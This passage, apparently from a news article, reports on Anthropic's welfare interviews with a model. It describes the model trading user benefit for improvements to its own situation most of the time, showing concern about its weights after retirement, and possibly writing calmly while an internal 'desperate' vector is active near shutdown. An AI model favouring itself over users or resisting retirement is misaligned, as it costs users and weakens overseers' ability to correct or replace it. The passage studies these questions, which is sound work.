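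The model's choices were less detached. Anthropic asked it to choose between improvements to its own situation and benefits to users. It chose the improvement over saving a user several hours 83 per cent of the time, but over sparing someone a minor harm, such as an insulting message, only 12 per cent of the time. A selfish agent would have put itself first in both cases. Its answers also showed much more concern than its predecessors' about what happens to its weights, the stored numbers that define the model, when Anthropic retires it. These answers depended on the wording, and the 83 per cent figure fell to 59 per cent when the question didn't mention Anthropic's model welfare team.

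Interviews also cannot show how a model would react to a real threat. A model can write calmly while its "desperate" vector is active, so its calm answers would be more convincing if the vector's activation also stayed low when someone was about to switch the model off.
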